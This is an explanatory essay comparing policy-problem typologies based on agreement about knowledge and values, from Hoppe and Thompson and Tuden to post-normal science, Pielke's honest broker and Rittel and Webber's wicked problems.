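# Policy problem typologies based on agreement about knowledge and values

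## What does it mean to classify a policy problem by agreement?

Policy analysis is the study of how governments decide what to do and how they might decide better. Since the 1950s, scholars in the field have proposed typologies that sort public problems into a few kinds so that a government can handle each kind in a way that suits it. One family of typologies sorts problems by how far the people involved agree on the relevant knowledge and on the values at stake, rather than by subject, cost or responsible ministry. Combining these two criteria gives a table of four cells, and most writers recommend a way of deciding for each cell.

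### A problem as a gap between "is" and "ought"

Robert Hoppe, a Dutch political scientist who has worked on these typologies for decades, defines a problem in *The social and political construction of public policy problems* (2014) as a gap between a moral standard and an image of how the world is or will be. Suppose cars injure thirty cyclists a year in a town. The injuries become a problem only when somebody compares them with a standard, such as that nobody should get hurt riding to work. Someone who thinks the town should do no worse than its neighbours may see no problem if the next town has forty injuries.

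Anyone who states a problem therefore makes both a factual claim and a value claim, and a listener can reject either. The listener can say that the hospital counts are wrong, or accept the counts and say that cyclists take the risk knowingly and the council owes them nothing. New data might settle the dispute about the counts, but not the one about what the council owes cyclists.

Hoppe describes another kind of rejection, in which people accept the fact and the standard but deny that one bears on the other. His example is Amsterdam in the later 1980s, where the city government treated preferential treatment for women as a means to equal treatment of the sexes. In the political climate of the time, he says, a critic who called the programme ineffective, or a breach of non-discrimination, would have lost both politically and in court. People agreed on the link between the norm and the programme,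 but that agreement was specific to the time and place. Hoppe lists three things on which people may or may not agree, but builds his typology from only two of them, facts and values. The lack of an axis for disputes about the link is a real omission, since many political arguments seem to be of this sort.

Some philosophers have long doubted that facts and values can be separated. Hoppe concedes most of this objection, since what people observe depends on the concepts they bring, but he defends the distinction on practical grounds. Scientists, officials and politicians divide their work along this line every day, even though they argue about where it runs. People also agree more about how to convince experts of a factual claim than about how to show that one ethical claim is better than another. In *Sustainability assessment as problem structuring*, Dijk, de Kraker and colleagues (2017)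 find the same division in environmental work. An assessor needs different methods to find out what a plant emits and what a filter costs than to find out what the people concerned mean by "sustainable".

### Two axes and four cells

The knowledge axis shows how much the people involved agree on, and how certain they are about, the facts, causes and means relevant to a problem. The value axis shows how much they agree on the norms, interests and goals at stake. Both are matters of degree, and dividing each axis in two produces the familiar two-by-two table. The terms "structured" and "unstructured" come from Hoppe and his colleague Matthijs Hisschemöller.

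| | Values agreed | Values contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge settled** | Structured problem: road maintenance | Moderately structured problem, ends disputed: abortion law |
| **Knowledge uncertain or contested** | Moderately structured problem, means disputed: traffic safety | Unstructured problem: the future of car transport |

Road maintenance is about as close as public life gets to a structured problem. Drivers, councillors and engineers all want a sound surface, and engineers know how to make one. Hoppe compares such problems to a jigsaw puzzle, which may have many pieces, but the pieces are given and fit together in only one way. The table classifies problems by agreement rather than difficulty, so Hoppe counts putting a man on the moon as structured even though it was enormously complex.

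In traffic safety, everybody wants fewer deaths, but people are uncertain or disagree about which measures will work. They therefore argue about what research to commission, who should pay for a measure that may not work, and who bears the risk if it has side effects.

Abortion law is the reverse case. When the issue reached the political agenda in the Netherlands, doctors already had a new and fully safe technique, so medical knowledge was not the obstacle. The Dutch argued first about whether abortion was permissible, and later about what conditions might make it so and how to establish that a case met them.

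People disagree about what the goal should be for the future of car transport (mobility, clean air, quiet streets, a smaller role for the car altogether) and about what any given policy would do. They also disagree about which issues are part of the problem. Such problems overlap heavily with what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called wicked problems.

Three of these four examples concern roads, so the cell evidently depends on which question people are asking about the road, and who is asking, rather than on the subject matter. A problem can also change cells over time. Hoppe cites car mobility as a problem that went from structured to unstructured because of the side effects of an established technology. Even road maintenance would change cells if someone objected that smoother roads mean faster traffic.

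### Certain, agreed among experts, agreed among everyone

Writers define the knowledge axis differently. Hoppe (2017), in *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design*, treats it as certainty, meaning how far people can trust the available knowledge as a basis for collective action. Tuinstra and de Wit, in *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*, a course text for environmental scientists, also write of certainty, but their diagram labels it consensus. Dijk and colleagues ask how far people regard the means to a goal as available and unproblematic. If the axis measures consensus, an analyst also has to say whose consensus it is. Hoppe's 2014 article mentions political, administrative and scientific forums, the media and public opinion, and agreement could be high in one of these and low in another.

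So at least three quantities are involved: how certain the evidence makes a matter, how much the experts agree about it, and how much everyone affected agrees about it.

A made-up example shows how certainty differs from expert agreement. A transport ministry asks two panels of ten engineers how likely it is that a lower speed limit will cut road deaths by a fifth. On the first panel, all ten answer 50%. On the second, five answer 5% and five answer 95%. Both panels average 50%, but the first agrees completely that the outcome is uncertain, while the second is divided between engineers who are each nearly certain. The unanimous panel belongs near the bottom of the knowledge axis if the axis means certainty, but at the top if it means agreement. The ministry's next step should probably also depend on which panel it has. A trial of the new limit would be informative for the unanimous engineers,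 whereas with the divided ones it makes sense to find out first why they read the existing evidence so differently.

Climate scientists have a working practice for keeping these things separate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on the climate, and Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, asked its author teams to rate each finding twice. Evidence could be limited, medium or robust, and agreement could be low, medium or high. That gives nine combinations, among them high agreement on limited evidence. The note also fixes a vocabulary for probabilities, in which "about as likely as not" stands for 33 to 66%, and authors may not use that phrase to cover a lack of knowledge. A team can thus agree that an outcome is roughly a toss-up, which is a different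 report from having no idea. (The separation is not complete. Teams may then combine evidence and agreement into a single level of "confidence", which brings back some of the blurring.)

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Many eighteenth-century scientists worked with the caloric theory, which held that heat is an invisible fluid and which physicists later abandoned. The philosopher Boaz Miller recounts in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that some of these scientists believed in the fluid and others regarded it as a useful device, but all were committed to reasoning with it.

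Sometimes experts only appear to agree. Miller cites the historian John Beatty's account of a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. Leading geneticists drafted it as a consensus statement, although they seriously disagreed about safe levels of exposure. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. An official who relied on the report to place radiation safety on the knowledge axis would have put it in the wrong place, and the apparent unanimity would have given no sign of the mistake.

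Miller proposes that outsiders should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He thinks this holds when the experts share standards of evidence, when several different lines of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and when the people who agree are socially diverse, which makes a common bias a less likely explanation. These conditions are matters of degree, and they are much harder to check than whether the experts agree. I think a typology should be judged on whether it checks them. A typology that classifies the knowledge about a problem as settled because the experts agree has not checked whether knowledge best explains their agreement.

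*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "They are also a good deal harder to check than a show of hands, and anyone who files a problem under 'knowledge settled' merely because the experts agree has skipped the checking.")*

Agreement within a panel may not extend to everyone affected, and people outside the panel may know things its members do not. When the Netherlands introduced market incentives into health insurance, the policy depended on citizens shopping around for cheaper packages. According to Hoppe (2018), in *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, policymakers vastly overestimated citizens' willingness and skill to do so.

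The value axis has a similar ambiguity, though writers discuss it less. Hoppe counts a problem as unstructured if people are in sharp conflict over values or if their preferences are volatile. These are different situations, and a procedure that suits two camps that know what they want probably will not suit a public that has not made up its mind.

### The matching claim

Most of the interest in these typologies comes from the matching claim, that each type of problem calls for its own decision procedure and that a mismatch does harm. Hoppe (2022) applies this claim to whole political systems in *The plural democracies of problems*, a chapter first printed in 2010. He says representative democracies are good at routine bargaining and at handing standard issues to professionals and courts, but look less well equipped for ethically divisive or unstructured problems, which need more deliberation.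 Tuinstra and de Wit apply the idea to scientists, who can solve structured problems but mainly help others recognise what the problem is when it is unstructured.

A council would waste time by convening a citizens' assembly over every pothole, because people rarely disagree about fixing them. Surgeons can give a ministry sound advice about the surgical risks of abortion, but that advice won't settle the debate over abortion law, which isn't about surgical risk.

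The typology can guide the choice of procedure only if officials can identify a problem's type beforehand and the best procedure depends on the type. If broad consultation worked best for every problem, officials would not need the typology to choose a procedure, even if the four types were real. A further complication, according to Tuinstra and de Wit, is that producing knowledge is itself likely to change the nature of the issue. Hoppe advises policy designers to treat every problem as unstructured at first and to spend up to a third or half of their analysis time on finding the right problem, so any matching of procedure to type would come later.

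### Description, advice, or a way to expose disagreement

How much we should demand of a typology depends on what we take it to be. If it is a description, it implies that public problems differ along these two axes, and perhaps that they cluster in the four cells. Hoppe claims less. He calls the cells ideal types, deliberate simplifications that emphasize some features and leave out others, and he expects hybrids. Turnbull (2006) raises a more basic objection in *How Should We Theorise Public Policy?*, arguing that the language of problem solving defines a complex problem as a single thing and so obscures differences of opinion about it. Putting "car transport" in a cell already assumes that it is one problem.

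As advice, the typology is only as good as the matching claim, and the test is whether officials who follow it make better decisions than those who do not. *Rules of thumb for structuring problems* (2023), from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), offers the four types to practitioners as practical guidance, along with steps for defining a problem.

The table can also help reveal disagreement, and for this it matters little whether any problem fits a cell. Suppose a transport official, a traffic engineer and a resident each mark where they think a new ring road belongs. The official marks it as structured, the engineer doubts the traffic forecasts, and the resident does not want more cars in the city at all. Averaging their marks would hide these differences. Hoppe expects policymakers to prefer the structured cell because they can delegate technical problems to experts,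 and he thinks they may screen out complicating information without noticing. If he is right, it makes sense to question the official's mark first.

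## Which decision procedure was proposed for each degree of agreement?

In 1959, before Hoppe, the American sociologist James Thompson and his colleague Arthur Tuden published a two-by-two table of this kind. Later writers drew up versions for environmental risk, city planning and scientific advice. The tables look much alike, but the recommended procedures differ, most of all when people agree on neither facts nor values.

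### Thompson and Tuden: how a group should choose

Thompson and Tuden wrote about organisations. They considered whether the members of the group that has to choose agree about causation, meaning which action leads to which outcome, and whether they agree about which outcome they prefer.

If they agree on both, the choice is a matter of computation. Somebody works out which option gives the most of what everyone wants, and a bureaucracy can leave this to its specialists. If the members want the same outcome but disagree about how to get it, they have to rely on judgment. Thompson and Tuden imagine a body of equals, which they call a collegium, whose members all look at the evidence and then vote. Members who agree about causes but want different outcomes need a compromise, and the right body for that is one in which every faction has representatives. (A vote of experts would be useless, since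 the experts already agree.)

For a group that agrees on neither knowledge nor values, Thompson and Tuden proposed inspiration. Someone, perhaps a charismatic leader in a crisis, offers a new picture of the situation that the others are willing to accept. This is hard to see as a procedure, because a manager can convene a voting panel or a negotiation but cannot arrange for a charismatic leader to appear. A group may also follow such a leader into a bad decision. Thompson and Tuden suspected that a group in this position would usually avoid the issue.

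When Thompson reused the table in *Organizations in Action* (1967), he asked whether beliefs about causes were certain, rather than whether people agreed on them. The engineers who all gave the lower speed limit a 50% chance agree about causation, so the ministry can compute under the 1959 version, but because they are uncertain, it needs judgment under the 1967 version.

### Douglas and Wildavsky: a question mark in the last cell

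In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky classify problems by whether knowledge about a danger is certain or uncertain, and whether people's consent to the prospects before them is complete or contested. Where knowledge is certain and consent complete, they call the problem technical and the solution calculation. Where consent is complete but knowledge is uncertain, the problem is one of information and the solution is research. Where knowledge is certain but consent is contested, the problem is disagreement and the solution is "coercion or discussion". Where knowledge is uncertain and consent contested, the problem is both knowledge and consent, and they put a question mark in place of a solution. They thought this last case described the technological dangers of their own time.

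None of the other schemes lists coercion as a decision procedure. This seems a fault, since governments routinely impose taxes and compulsory purchases on people who never agreed to them.

The rest of the book makes the table harder to use. Douglas and Wildavsky argue that nobody can be aware of most dangers, so nobody can calculate the total risk, and people pick out the dangers that their way of living together disposes them to fear. If so, consent and knowledge are not independent, because what people accept as known depends partly on their camp. The British geographer John Adams develops this in a handbook chapter also titled *Risk and Culture* (2016). He distinguishes risks that people perceive directly, such as climbing a tree, risks they perceive through science, such as cholera, and risks on which scientists "don't know or cannot agree", such as pesticide residues. In the third group,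 people fall back on their biases, and he describes one camp that assumes a thing is dangerous until proven safe and another that trusts nature to be forgiving.

Research may then not have the effect shown in the table. A new study could turn an uncertain problem into a technical one, but it could also give each camp more findings to choose from, which would move the problem into the cell marked with a question mark.

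### Christensen: goals and technology

The planning scholar Karen Christensen came to her version of the typology through wicked problems. In *A Career in Planning*, Christensen (2017) recalls that she arrived at Berkeley eager to learn the most advanced methods, then took a course with Rittel and Webber in which "we learned that we couldn't plan!!" She began to ask under what conditions the textbook method would work, and her answer became the matrix in *Coping with Uncertainty in Planning* (Christensen, 1985).

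Her axes are whether planners know a technology, meaning any means that works, and whether people agree on the goal. When both are true, planners can use programming, meaning standard rules and routines. They should experiment if only the goal is agreed, and bargain if only the technology is known. When neither is true, a condition she calls chaos, planners first have to help people find out what the problem is. This is more useful than waiting for inspiration, because a planner can start looking for the problem.

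Christensen's later history of planning theory describes much the same positions. Planners using the rational model took the goal as given and looked for the right actions. Incremental planners also had a goal but expected to learn by trial and error what would achieve it. Later theorists saw many competing versions of the goal. These positions correspond fairly well to programming, experimentation and bargaining, although Christensen does not make this comparison.

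The same history shows a weakness in "bargaining" as advice. The planning theorists Judith Innes and Susan Fainstein both start from conflicting goals. Innes, with her co-author David Booher, attributes much of the conflict to misunderstanding and recommends dialogue until the parties reach an outcome that suits them all. Fainstein sees competing interests and wants planners to press for outcomes that benefit the people least able to defend themselves. A planner who has correctly identified the cell still has to choose between these approaches. When Christensen analysed interviews with 119 exemplary planners, she found that they did some of both and tailored their strategies to political, bureaucratic and resource constraints, none of which is an axis of her matrix.

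Writers have also proposed more than one procedure for dealing with an unknown technology. Moroni and Chiffi (2022), in *Uncertainty and Planning*, endorse Christensen's advice that planners should "address uncertainty, not ignore it", but they propose rules that forbid a harm and let citizens choose how to avoid it. Their example is an Italian building code that tried to save drinking water by requiring rainwater tanks of at least 35 litres per square metre of roof. They argue that a ban on watering gardens with drinking water would serve the same goal without requiring the town to know anything about tanks. Under such a rule, householders would do the experimenting that Christensen assigns to planners.

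### Post-normal science: stakes in place of agreement

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz asked the narrower question of what kind of science a government needs when it makes a decision. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), they take the word "normal" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who used it for routine puzzle-solving. They think that puzzle-solving is no longer enough for issues in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

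One axis of their diagram is systems uncertainties, which has three grades. Technical uncertainty is inexactness, such as the error of a measuring instrument, and standard statistics can handle it. Methodological uncertainty concerns whether a theory or source is reliable, and requires professional judgment. Epistemological uncertainty borders on ignorance, for example when modellers suspect that their model leaves out something important but cannot say what.

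The other axis is decision stakes, which Funtowicz and Ravetz define as all the costs, benefits and value commitments that the various stakeholders have in the issue. This differs from the value axis of the older tables because people can have a great deal at stake and still agree, as the passengers on a sinking ship do. But they also describe the stakes as ranging from simple purposes, through a client's more complex ones, to conflicting purposes, which looks like disagreement. So the axis measures both the size of the stakes and the conflict over them.

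The diagram has three zones instead of four cells. Applied science is enough where both uncertainties and stakes are low. Professional consultancy surrounds it and covers cases that call for the skill of a doctor or an engineer. Two safety engineers may well produce different analyses of the same plant, which Funtowicz and Ravetz consider no more scandalous than two architects producing different designs. Post-normal science is the outermost zone and covers problems where either uncertainties or stakes are high. An issue with settled facts and conflicting purposes therefore shares a zone with one that has agreed purposes and deep uncertainty. Thompson and Tuden would have sent the first to negotiation and the second to a vote of informed judges.

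For the outer zone, post-normal science, Funtowicz and Ravetz prescribe an extended peer community, in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps check the quality of the work. In ordinary research, specialists check one another's work. In applied science the users of a result also have a say about its quality, and in consultancy the client does. Funtowicz and Ravetz argue mainly that extending the checking to everyone with a stake gives better knowledge. People who live with a problem notice its symptoms first, and they have good reason to question official reassurance. For example, local citizens were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of what doctors now call Lyme disease. Funtowicz makes the same case in a later summary. He concedes that such people lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own, but adds that official experts lack practical knowledge and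 have biases too.

The Lyme example is a good one, but it supports only part of the claim. The residents supplied an observation that doctors could then investigate by ordinary means, but this doesn't show that residents can judge the quality of the resulting studies. Funtowicz and Ravetz also suggest that complementary medicine is close to a model case of post-normal science, which many readers will take as a warning about what an extended peer community might approve.

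Funtowicz and Ravetz think an issue can move from one zone to another. New research adds facts, positions become clearer, and applied science can then handle parts of the problem. In their account of lead in petrol, people eventually agreed that the hazard was unacceptable, although conclusive evidence was still missing. Dioxin is their example of a "yo-yo risk", which experts keep rating higher and then lower. They think a government should admit the uncertainty about such substances rather than present each new scientific verdict as the true one.

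### Pielke: a decision tree for the individual scientist

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, gives scientists a small decision tree for choosing among four roles.

At the first fork, the scientist asks whether people agree on values *and* uncertainty is low. Pielke explains this with a thought experiment, which a review in American Scientist recounts. In what he calls tornado politics, about fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado may be coming. They all want to live, so once somebody finds out where it is heading, they know what to do. In what he calls abortion politics, the same people must decide whether to permit abortion, which no scientific report could settle for them.

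On the tornado branch, the scientist's role depends next on whether the work connects directly to a decision. If it doesn't, the scientist acts as a Pure Scientist, who publishes findings and leaves others to use them. If policymakers need a factual question answered, the scientist acts as a Science Arbiter. In a University of Colorado Boulder podcast (2023), Pielke gives the committees that advise on vaccine approval as an example and says that expert committees generally perform this role well.

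On the abortion branch, a scientist who wants to reduce the range of choice is an Issue Advocate; Pielke's examples of advocacy are "just stop oil" and "vaccinate your children". A scientist who does not can be an Honest Broker of Policy Alternatives and explain the options and what each would probably lead to. In *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book, Adler (2007) notes that the broker takes part in the decision as openly as the advocate but has no stake in the outcome.

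The tree is much like the post-normal diagram. Only problems with both agreed values and low uncertainty go down the tornado branch. All others go down the abortion branch, including those on which people agree about values but don't know enough. Yet nearly all of Pielke's argument about abortion politics concerns values. The agricultural economist David Pannell sums up the argument as "science can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values", and his *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) gives climate change as an issue that scientists wrongly treat as a tornado. If science can help with uncertainty, a problem that is only uncertain would seem to need a good arbiter more than a broker or an advocate.

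The last fork also differs from the one before it. Whether people agree on values is a fact about the situation, but the scientist decides whether to narrow the range of choice. The situation rules out two roles and leaves the scientist to choose between the other two. Pielke accepts this, writing in the closing chapter that scientists have choices about if, how and when to engage. He worries mostly about those who hide the choice by presenting themselves as pure scientists while they promote a policy, which he calls stealth advocacy. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), describes a related habit among environmental scientists, who attacked the scientific errors of Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of mainstream climate policy, but neglected the argument about what sort of world people want to live in.

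It is hard for one person to know a subject well and have no stake in the outcome. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later restatement, Pielke puts more weight on institutions. He says that plenty of people volunteer as advocates, but that arbitration and honest brokering need organised support. A committee whose members have different preferences could probably come closer to the broker's role than any member could alone.

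### One limit on one chemical

Suppose a ministry proposes to halve the permitted concentration of an industrial chemical in drinking water. In the easiest version of this made-up case, toxicologists agree that the new limit would prevent four cancers a year, water companies agree that the filters would cost €8 million a year, and everyone accepts that the country should pay up to €3 million to prevent a cancer. The filters cost €2 million per cancer prevented, so the ministry should adopt the limit. All five schemes use roughly this procedure. Thompson and Tuden call it computation, Douglas and Wildavsky call it calculation, Christensen calls it programming, and Funtowicz and Ravetz call it applied science. Pielke would have the toxicologist act as a science arbiter who tells the ministry how many cancers to expect.

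If the example were a thousand times larger, the filters would cost €8 billion and prevent 4,000 cancers. The cost per cancer prevented would still be €2 million and people would still agree, so the procedure would stay the same under the four schemes based on agreement. But the decision stakes would be much higher, and on a literal reading Funtowicz and Ravetz would want an extended peer community. There is a case for that, because the consequences of an error in the toxicology would be a thousand times as large. If "high stakes" means conflicting purposes, they would not want one.

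If we return to the smaller numbers and only the toxicology is in doubt, the schemes give incompatible advice for the same cell. The toxicologists have studies of rats at high doses, and they disagree about what low doses do to people. Some suspect that small amounts are harmless or beneficial, an idea known as hormesis, which Adams gives as an example of long-running disagreement among scientists. Thompson and Tuden would have a panel of informed judges vote on the question, and the ministry would have its answer this year. Douglas and Wildavsky prescribe research, so the ministry would presumably wait. Christensen prescribes experimentation, so the ministry might try the limit in a few districts. With four cancers a year in the whole country, it would learn a good deal about filters from such a trial but almost nothing about cancer. Which advice suits a ministry depends on how quickly research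 could produce an answer and how easily the ministry could reverse a mistake, and no scheme has an axis for either.

Funtowicz and Ravetz would first ask how severe the uncertainty is. If it is about how far to trust the rat studies, the ministry needs a good consultant and maybe a second opinion. If it is close to ignorance, they would bring in the extended peer community. The toxicologist who follows Pielke's decision tree has to choose between advocating a limit and setting out the options, which might include a limit with a review after five years.

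In the next version, people agree on the toxicology but disagree about values. All four cancers occur in one valley near the factory, and the people there refuse to accept any of them in exchange for cheaper water. Water customers elsewhere say that €8 million would save more lives in hospitals. Thompson and Tuden would have representatives of both sides look for a compromise, and Christensen would have them bargain. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect either a discussion or a minister who imposes the limit. Pielke's advice to the toxicologist is the same as before.

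Funtowicz and Ravetz again call for extended peers, even though nobody disputes the science. People in the valley may know something that makes it less settled than it looked. One of Funtowicz and Ravetz's examples is a toxicant that regulators measure as an average, which can hide dangerous peaks and harm to susceptible groups. If the factory discharges its waste at night, its neighbours may be the ones who notice. Consulting them is an advantage over a scheme in which the official takes the knowledge as settled and starts the bargaining.

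When both facts and values are unsettled, Thompson and Tuden offer the ministry only inspiration, and Douglas and Wildavsky offer only a question mark. Christensen would have a planner ask whether the problem is really the limit, or instead the factory or the products that contain the chemical. Hisschemöller and Hoppe would also treat this as an occasion for learning. Funtowicz and Ravetz would start an open dialogue about the evidence, and an honest broker could add options that neither side had raised, such as a substitute for the chemical. A dispute of roughly this kind surrounds PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals. EnvJustice's *Post-normal science* page introduces a 2025 article by Layla Lomé van der Donk and Marcel Llavero-Pasquina on contested knowledge at places that PFAS have contaminated.

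Some of these differences disappear once we ask who is supposed to act. A minister can look for a compromise while a toxicologist sets out options and residents check the measurements. The disagreement about timing remains, because the ministry cannot both decide this year and wait for research. The schemes also leave open where the ministry should start. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that a pollution problem looks different depending on whether a process is presumed safe until proven dangerous or dangerous until proven safe. Somebody has to set that burden of proof before the evidence can count as sufficient, and setting it is partly a value judgment.

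### Who decides after the dialogue?

Suppose the extended peers have met for a year and agree that pollution in the water near the factory reaches dangerous peaks at night. The residents still want a limit of zero, and the factory still wants the old limit. Funtowicz and Ravetz hope that dialogue will produce creative solutions, but they do not explain who decides if it fails, or by what rule. Thompson and Tuden's account of "inspiration" is thin, but they at least distinguish a body that votes from one in which factions negotiate.

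Anna Wesselink and Robert Hoppe made this kind of objection in *If Post-Normal Science Is the Solution, What Is the Problem?* (2011). They argued that post-normal science does not describe politics in enough detail. Parliaments, ministries and parties already have ways of handling conflict, and people bring unequal power to them. An account of how science should serve policy therefore needs to explain how policy is made, and calling for dialogue among everyone affected is not enough.

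In their 1993 article, Funtowicz and Ravetz insist that they are describing a type of science, "not merely politics or public participation". On this view, the extended peers check the quality of the evidence, and somebody else may take the decision. This division of labour would be fair if they kept to it, but they also make the political claims that post-normal science can lead to the resolution of policy issues and to a more democratic science.

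They recognize that conflict can damage the checking. They write that some participants treat scientists as hired guns and that others will not listen to any evidence against their case. They ask whether such people are legitimate members of the community, and leave the question open. Ravetz apparently looks back on his own work in a later text for InSIS, an Oxford institute. He had relied on a committed community to maintain the quality of science, and he credits a student at Leeds with showing him that such a community is much harder to rely on where people are in conflict from the start. He also asks how anyone will tell real science by good citizens from "pseudo-science done by bad populists". These admissions concern the quality of the evidence, so I think Wesselink and Hoppe's objection about who decides, and how, still stands.

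| Scheme | Mainly advises | Facts and values settled | Only facts in doubt | Only values in dispute | Both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Tuden | A group making a choice | Computation | Judgment | Compromise | Inspiration |
| Douglas and Wildavsky | A society facing a danger | Calculation | Research | Coercion or discussion | "?" |
| Christensen | Planners | Programming | Experimentation | Bargaining | Chaos: find the problem |
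| Funtowicz and Ravetz | Those who produce and check evidence | Applied science, if stakes are low | Consultancy, or extended peers if the doubt is deep | Extended peers, if purposes conflict | Extended peers |
| Pielke | The individual scientist | Pure scientist or science arbiter | Issue advocate or honest broker | Issue advocate or honest broker | Issue advocate or honest broker |

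## What did Rittel and Webber mean by a wicked problem?

Horst Rittel, a professor of design, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning, taught Christensen at Berkeley. They doubted that planners could sort problems into kinds and look up a method for each. They thought nearly all public policy problems were "wicked". Planners could never define such problems conclusively or solve them for good, and they could not safely borrow a solution from a case that looked similar.

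### From a seminar to an article

C. West Churchman's *Wicked Problems* (1967), a guest editorial in *Management Science*, brought the term to a wider audience. Churchman, who was also at Berkeley, reported that Rittel had suggested the term in a recent seminar. It described social problems that are badly formulated, with confusing information, many decision makers whose values conflict, and effects that are hard to follow through the wider system. This early definition combines poor knowledge with conflicting values, which the agreement tables put on separate axes.

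Rittel and Webber presented a paper on the subject to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969. The published version, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), set out ten properties of wicked problems.

Rittel and Webber begin with Americans' protests, in the courts, in the streets and in election campaigns, against school programmes, redevelopment projects, policing, welfare offices and highway routes. They found the timing odd, since the professions seemed at last to be getting good at their work. Earlier generations of professionals had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built sewers, schools and hospitals. Most people had wanted these things, so the public could judge the professionals by efficiency, meaning how cheaply they did a job that somebody had already specified. By the late 1960s people were asking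 whether the professionals were doing the right job, and who would gain or lose from it.

The federal government had tried to answer such questions by stating its goals more clearly. A presidential commission on national goals reported in 1960, and agencies later tried to adopt a budgeting system that required them to specify the outcomes they wanted. Rittel and Webber say successes were rare. They thought the professions had made a serious mistake in assuming they could solve social problems the way scientists solve scientific ones.

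### Tame and wicked

To explain the mistake, Rittel and Webber draw what they call a cartoon, so they evidently knew they were exaggerating. On one side they put the problems that scientists and engineers have usually worked on, and they call these tame. Their examples are a mathematician solving an equation, an organic chemist working out the structure of an unknown compound, and a chess player looking for checkmate in five moves. All three know their goal, and it is clear whether they have reached it.

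A tame problem can still be very hard. A weak chess player may spend all evening looking for a checkmate without finding it, but if somebody shows him the moves, he can settle whether they work by checking them against the rules.

A wicked problem has no clear task and no clear point at which it is solved. Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean malignant, or tricky like a leprechaun, not to suggest that anyone involved is evil. They list ten properties of wicked problems and explain most of them by contrast with tame problems.

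| | Property of a wicked problem | How a tame problem differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has no definitive formulation. | Someone can write down everything a skilled solver needs to know. |
| 2 | It has no stopping rule. | The solver can tell when the job is done. |
| 3 | Solutions are good or bad, not true or false. | Other qualified people can check the answer and will normally agree. |
| 4 | No immediate or final test of a solution exists. | The few people involved can test a solution on the spot. |
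| 5 | Every attempt counts, because nobody can learn by trial and error. | The solver can try again without penalty. |
| 6 | Nobody can list all the possible solutions or permitted moves. | Chess has a finite set of rules, and mathematics has an explicit set of operations. |
| 7 | Every wicked problem is essentially unique. | One technique solves a whole class of equations. |
| 8 | Every wicked problem can be a symptom of another problem. | (Rittel and Webber offer no contrast.) |
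| 9 | People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the solution. | If the predicted effect does not occur, scientists reject the hypothesis. |
| 10 | The planner has no right to be wrong. | Scientists do not blame a colleague for a hypothesis that later fails. |

Rittel and Webber say wicked problems have "at least" ten properties, but they never say how many a problem must have to be wicked. Several properties also depend on one another. For example, they derive the lack of a stopping rule partly from the lack of a definitive formulation, since a planner who can always understand the problem better can always keep working. Counting properties would therefore be a poor way to measure how wicked a problem is.

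### Does stating the problem already solve it?

Rittel and Webber explain the first property with the example of poverty. Poverty partly means low income, which may result from a weak regional economy or from workers' lack of skills. If workers lack skills, the problem includes the schools, and someone has to ask where in the schools it lies. Other possible causes are poor physical or mental health, cultural deprivation, living in the wrong place, and a lack of political and social skills.

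Rittel and Webber use this example to argue that a planner cannot finish describing a problem before she starts to solve it, because what she needs to know depends on what she is thinking of doing. If she is considering job training, she needs to know which skills local employers cannot find. If she is considering clinics, she needs to know how many people are out of work because they are ill. She could collect all the relevant information at the start only if she already knew every possible solution, which nobody does.

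This seems right, but Rittel and Webber draw a much stronger conclusion, that finding the problem is the same thing as finding the solution. They say that once somebody identifies poor mental health services as part of the problem, "improve mental health services" follows trivially. If the services are poor because there are too few community centres, the solution is to provide more. If the centres treat people badly, the solution may be better training for therapists.

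The stronger conclusion conflicts with other parts of Rittel and Webber's article. In discussing the eighth property, they describe a problem as a discrepancy between how things are and how they ought to be, much as Hoppe does. An official can state the poverty problem this way without mentioning a cause or a remedy, for instance by saying that two million households live below a certain income and that none should. Earlier in the article, Rittel and Webber distinguish three tasks, which are defining a problem (how the present condition differs from the desired one), locating it (where in the web of causes the trouble lies) and identifying actions that would narrow the gap. In arguing for the first property, they treat these three tasks as one.

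Knowing the cause does not determine the remedy either. A cash benefit raises a family's income whether the family is poor because of illness, a lack of skills or a regional slump. Rittel and Webber mention that the United States was paying the poor substitutes for wages. One cause can also have several remedies. If workers lack skills, a government can train them, pay employers to train them, or attract firms that need the skills they already have.

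Another difficulty with the argument about information is that it also applies to some tame problems. A chemist with an unknown compound chooses the next test based on a guess about the answer, and could not have listed all the useful tests beforehand. Her problem is tame because her goal stays the same whatever she finds. She wants to know the compound's structure, and other chemists can check her result. In the poverty example, the goal may change. An official who began by trying to raise incomes may come to think that she should be reducing isolation, and then she needs a different measure of success.

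Even so, a weaker version of the claim holds, which is that a formulation favours some solutions without being identical to any of them. Formulating poverty as low income, for example, makes cash benefits look natural and community centres look irrelevant. This weaker claim is enough to support Rittel and Webber's practical conclusion. Textbooks of systems engineering, the approach used in military and space projects, told analysts to understand the problem, then gather and analyse information, and then work out a solution. If ideas about solutions affect which information matters, a planner cannot complete these phases in order.

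### Symptoms and explanations

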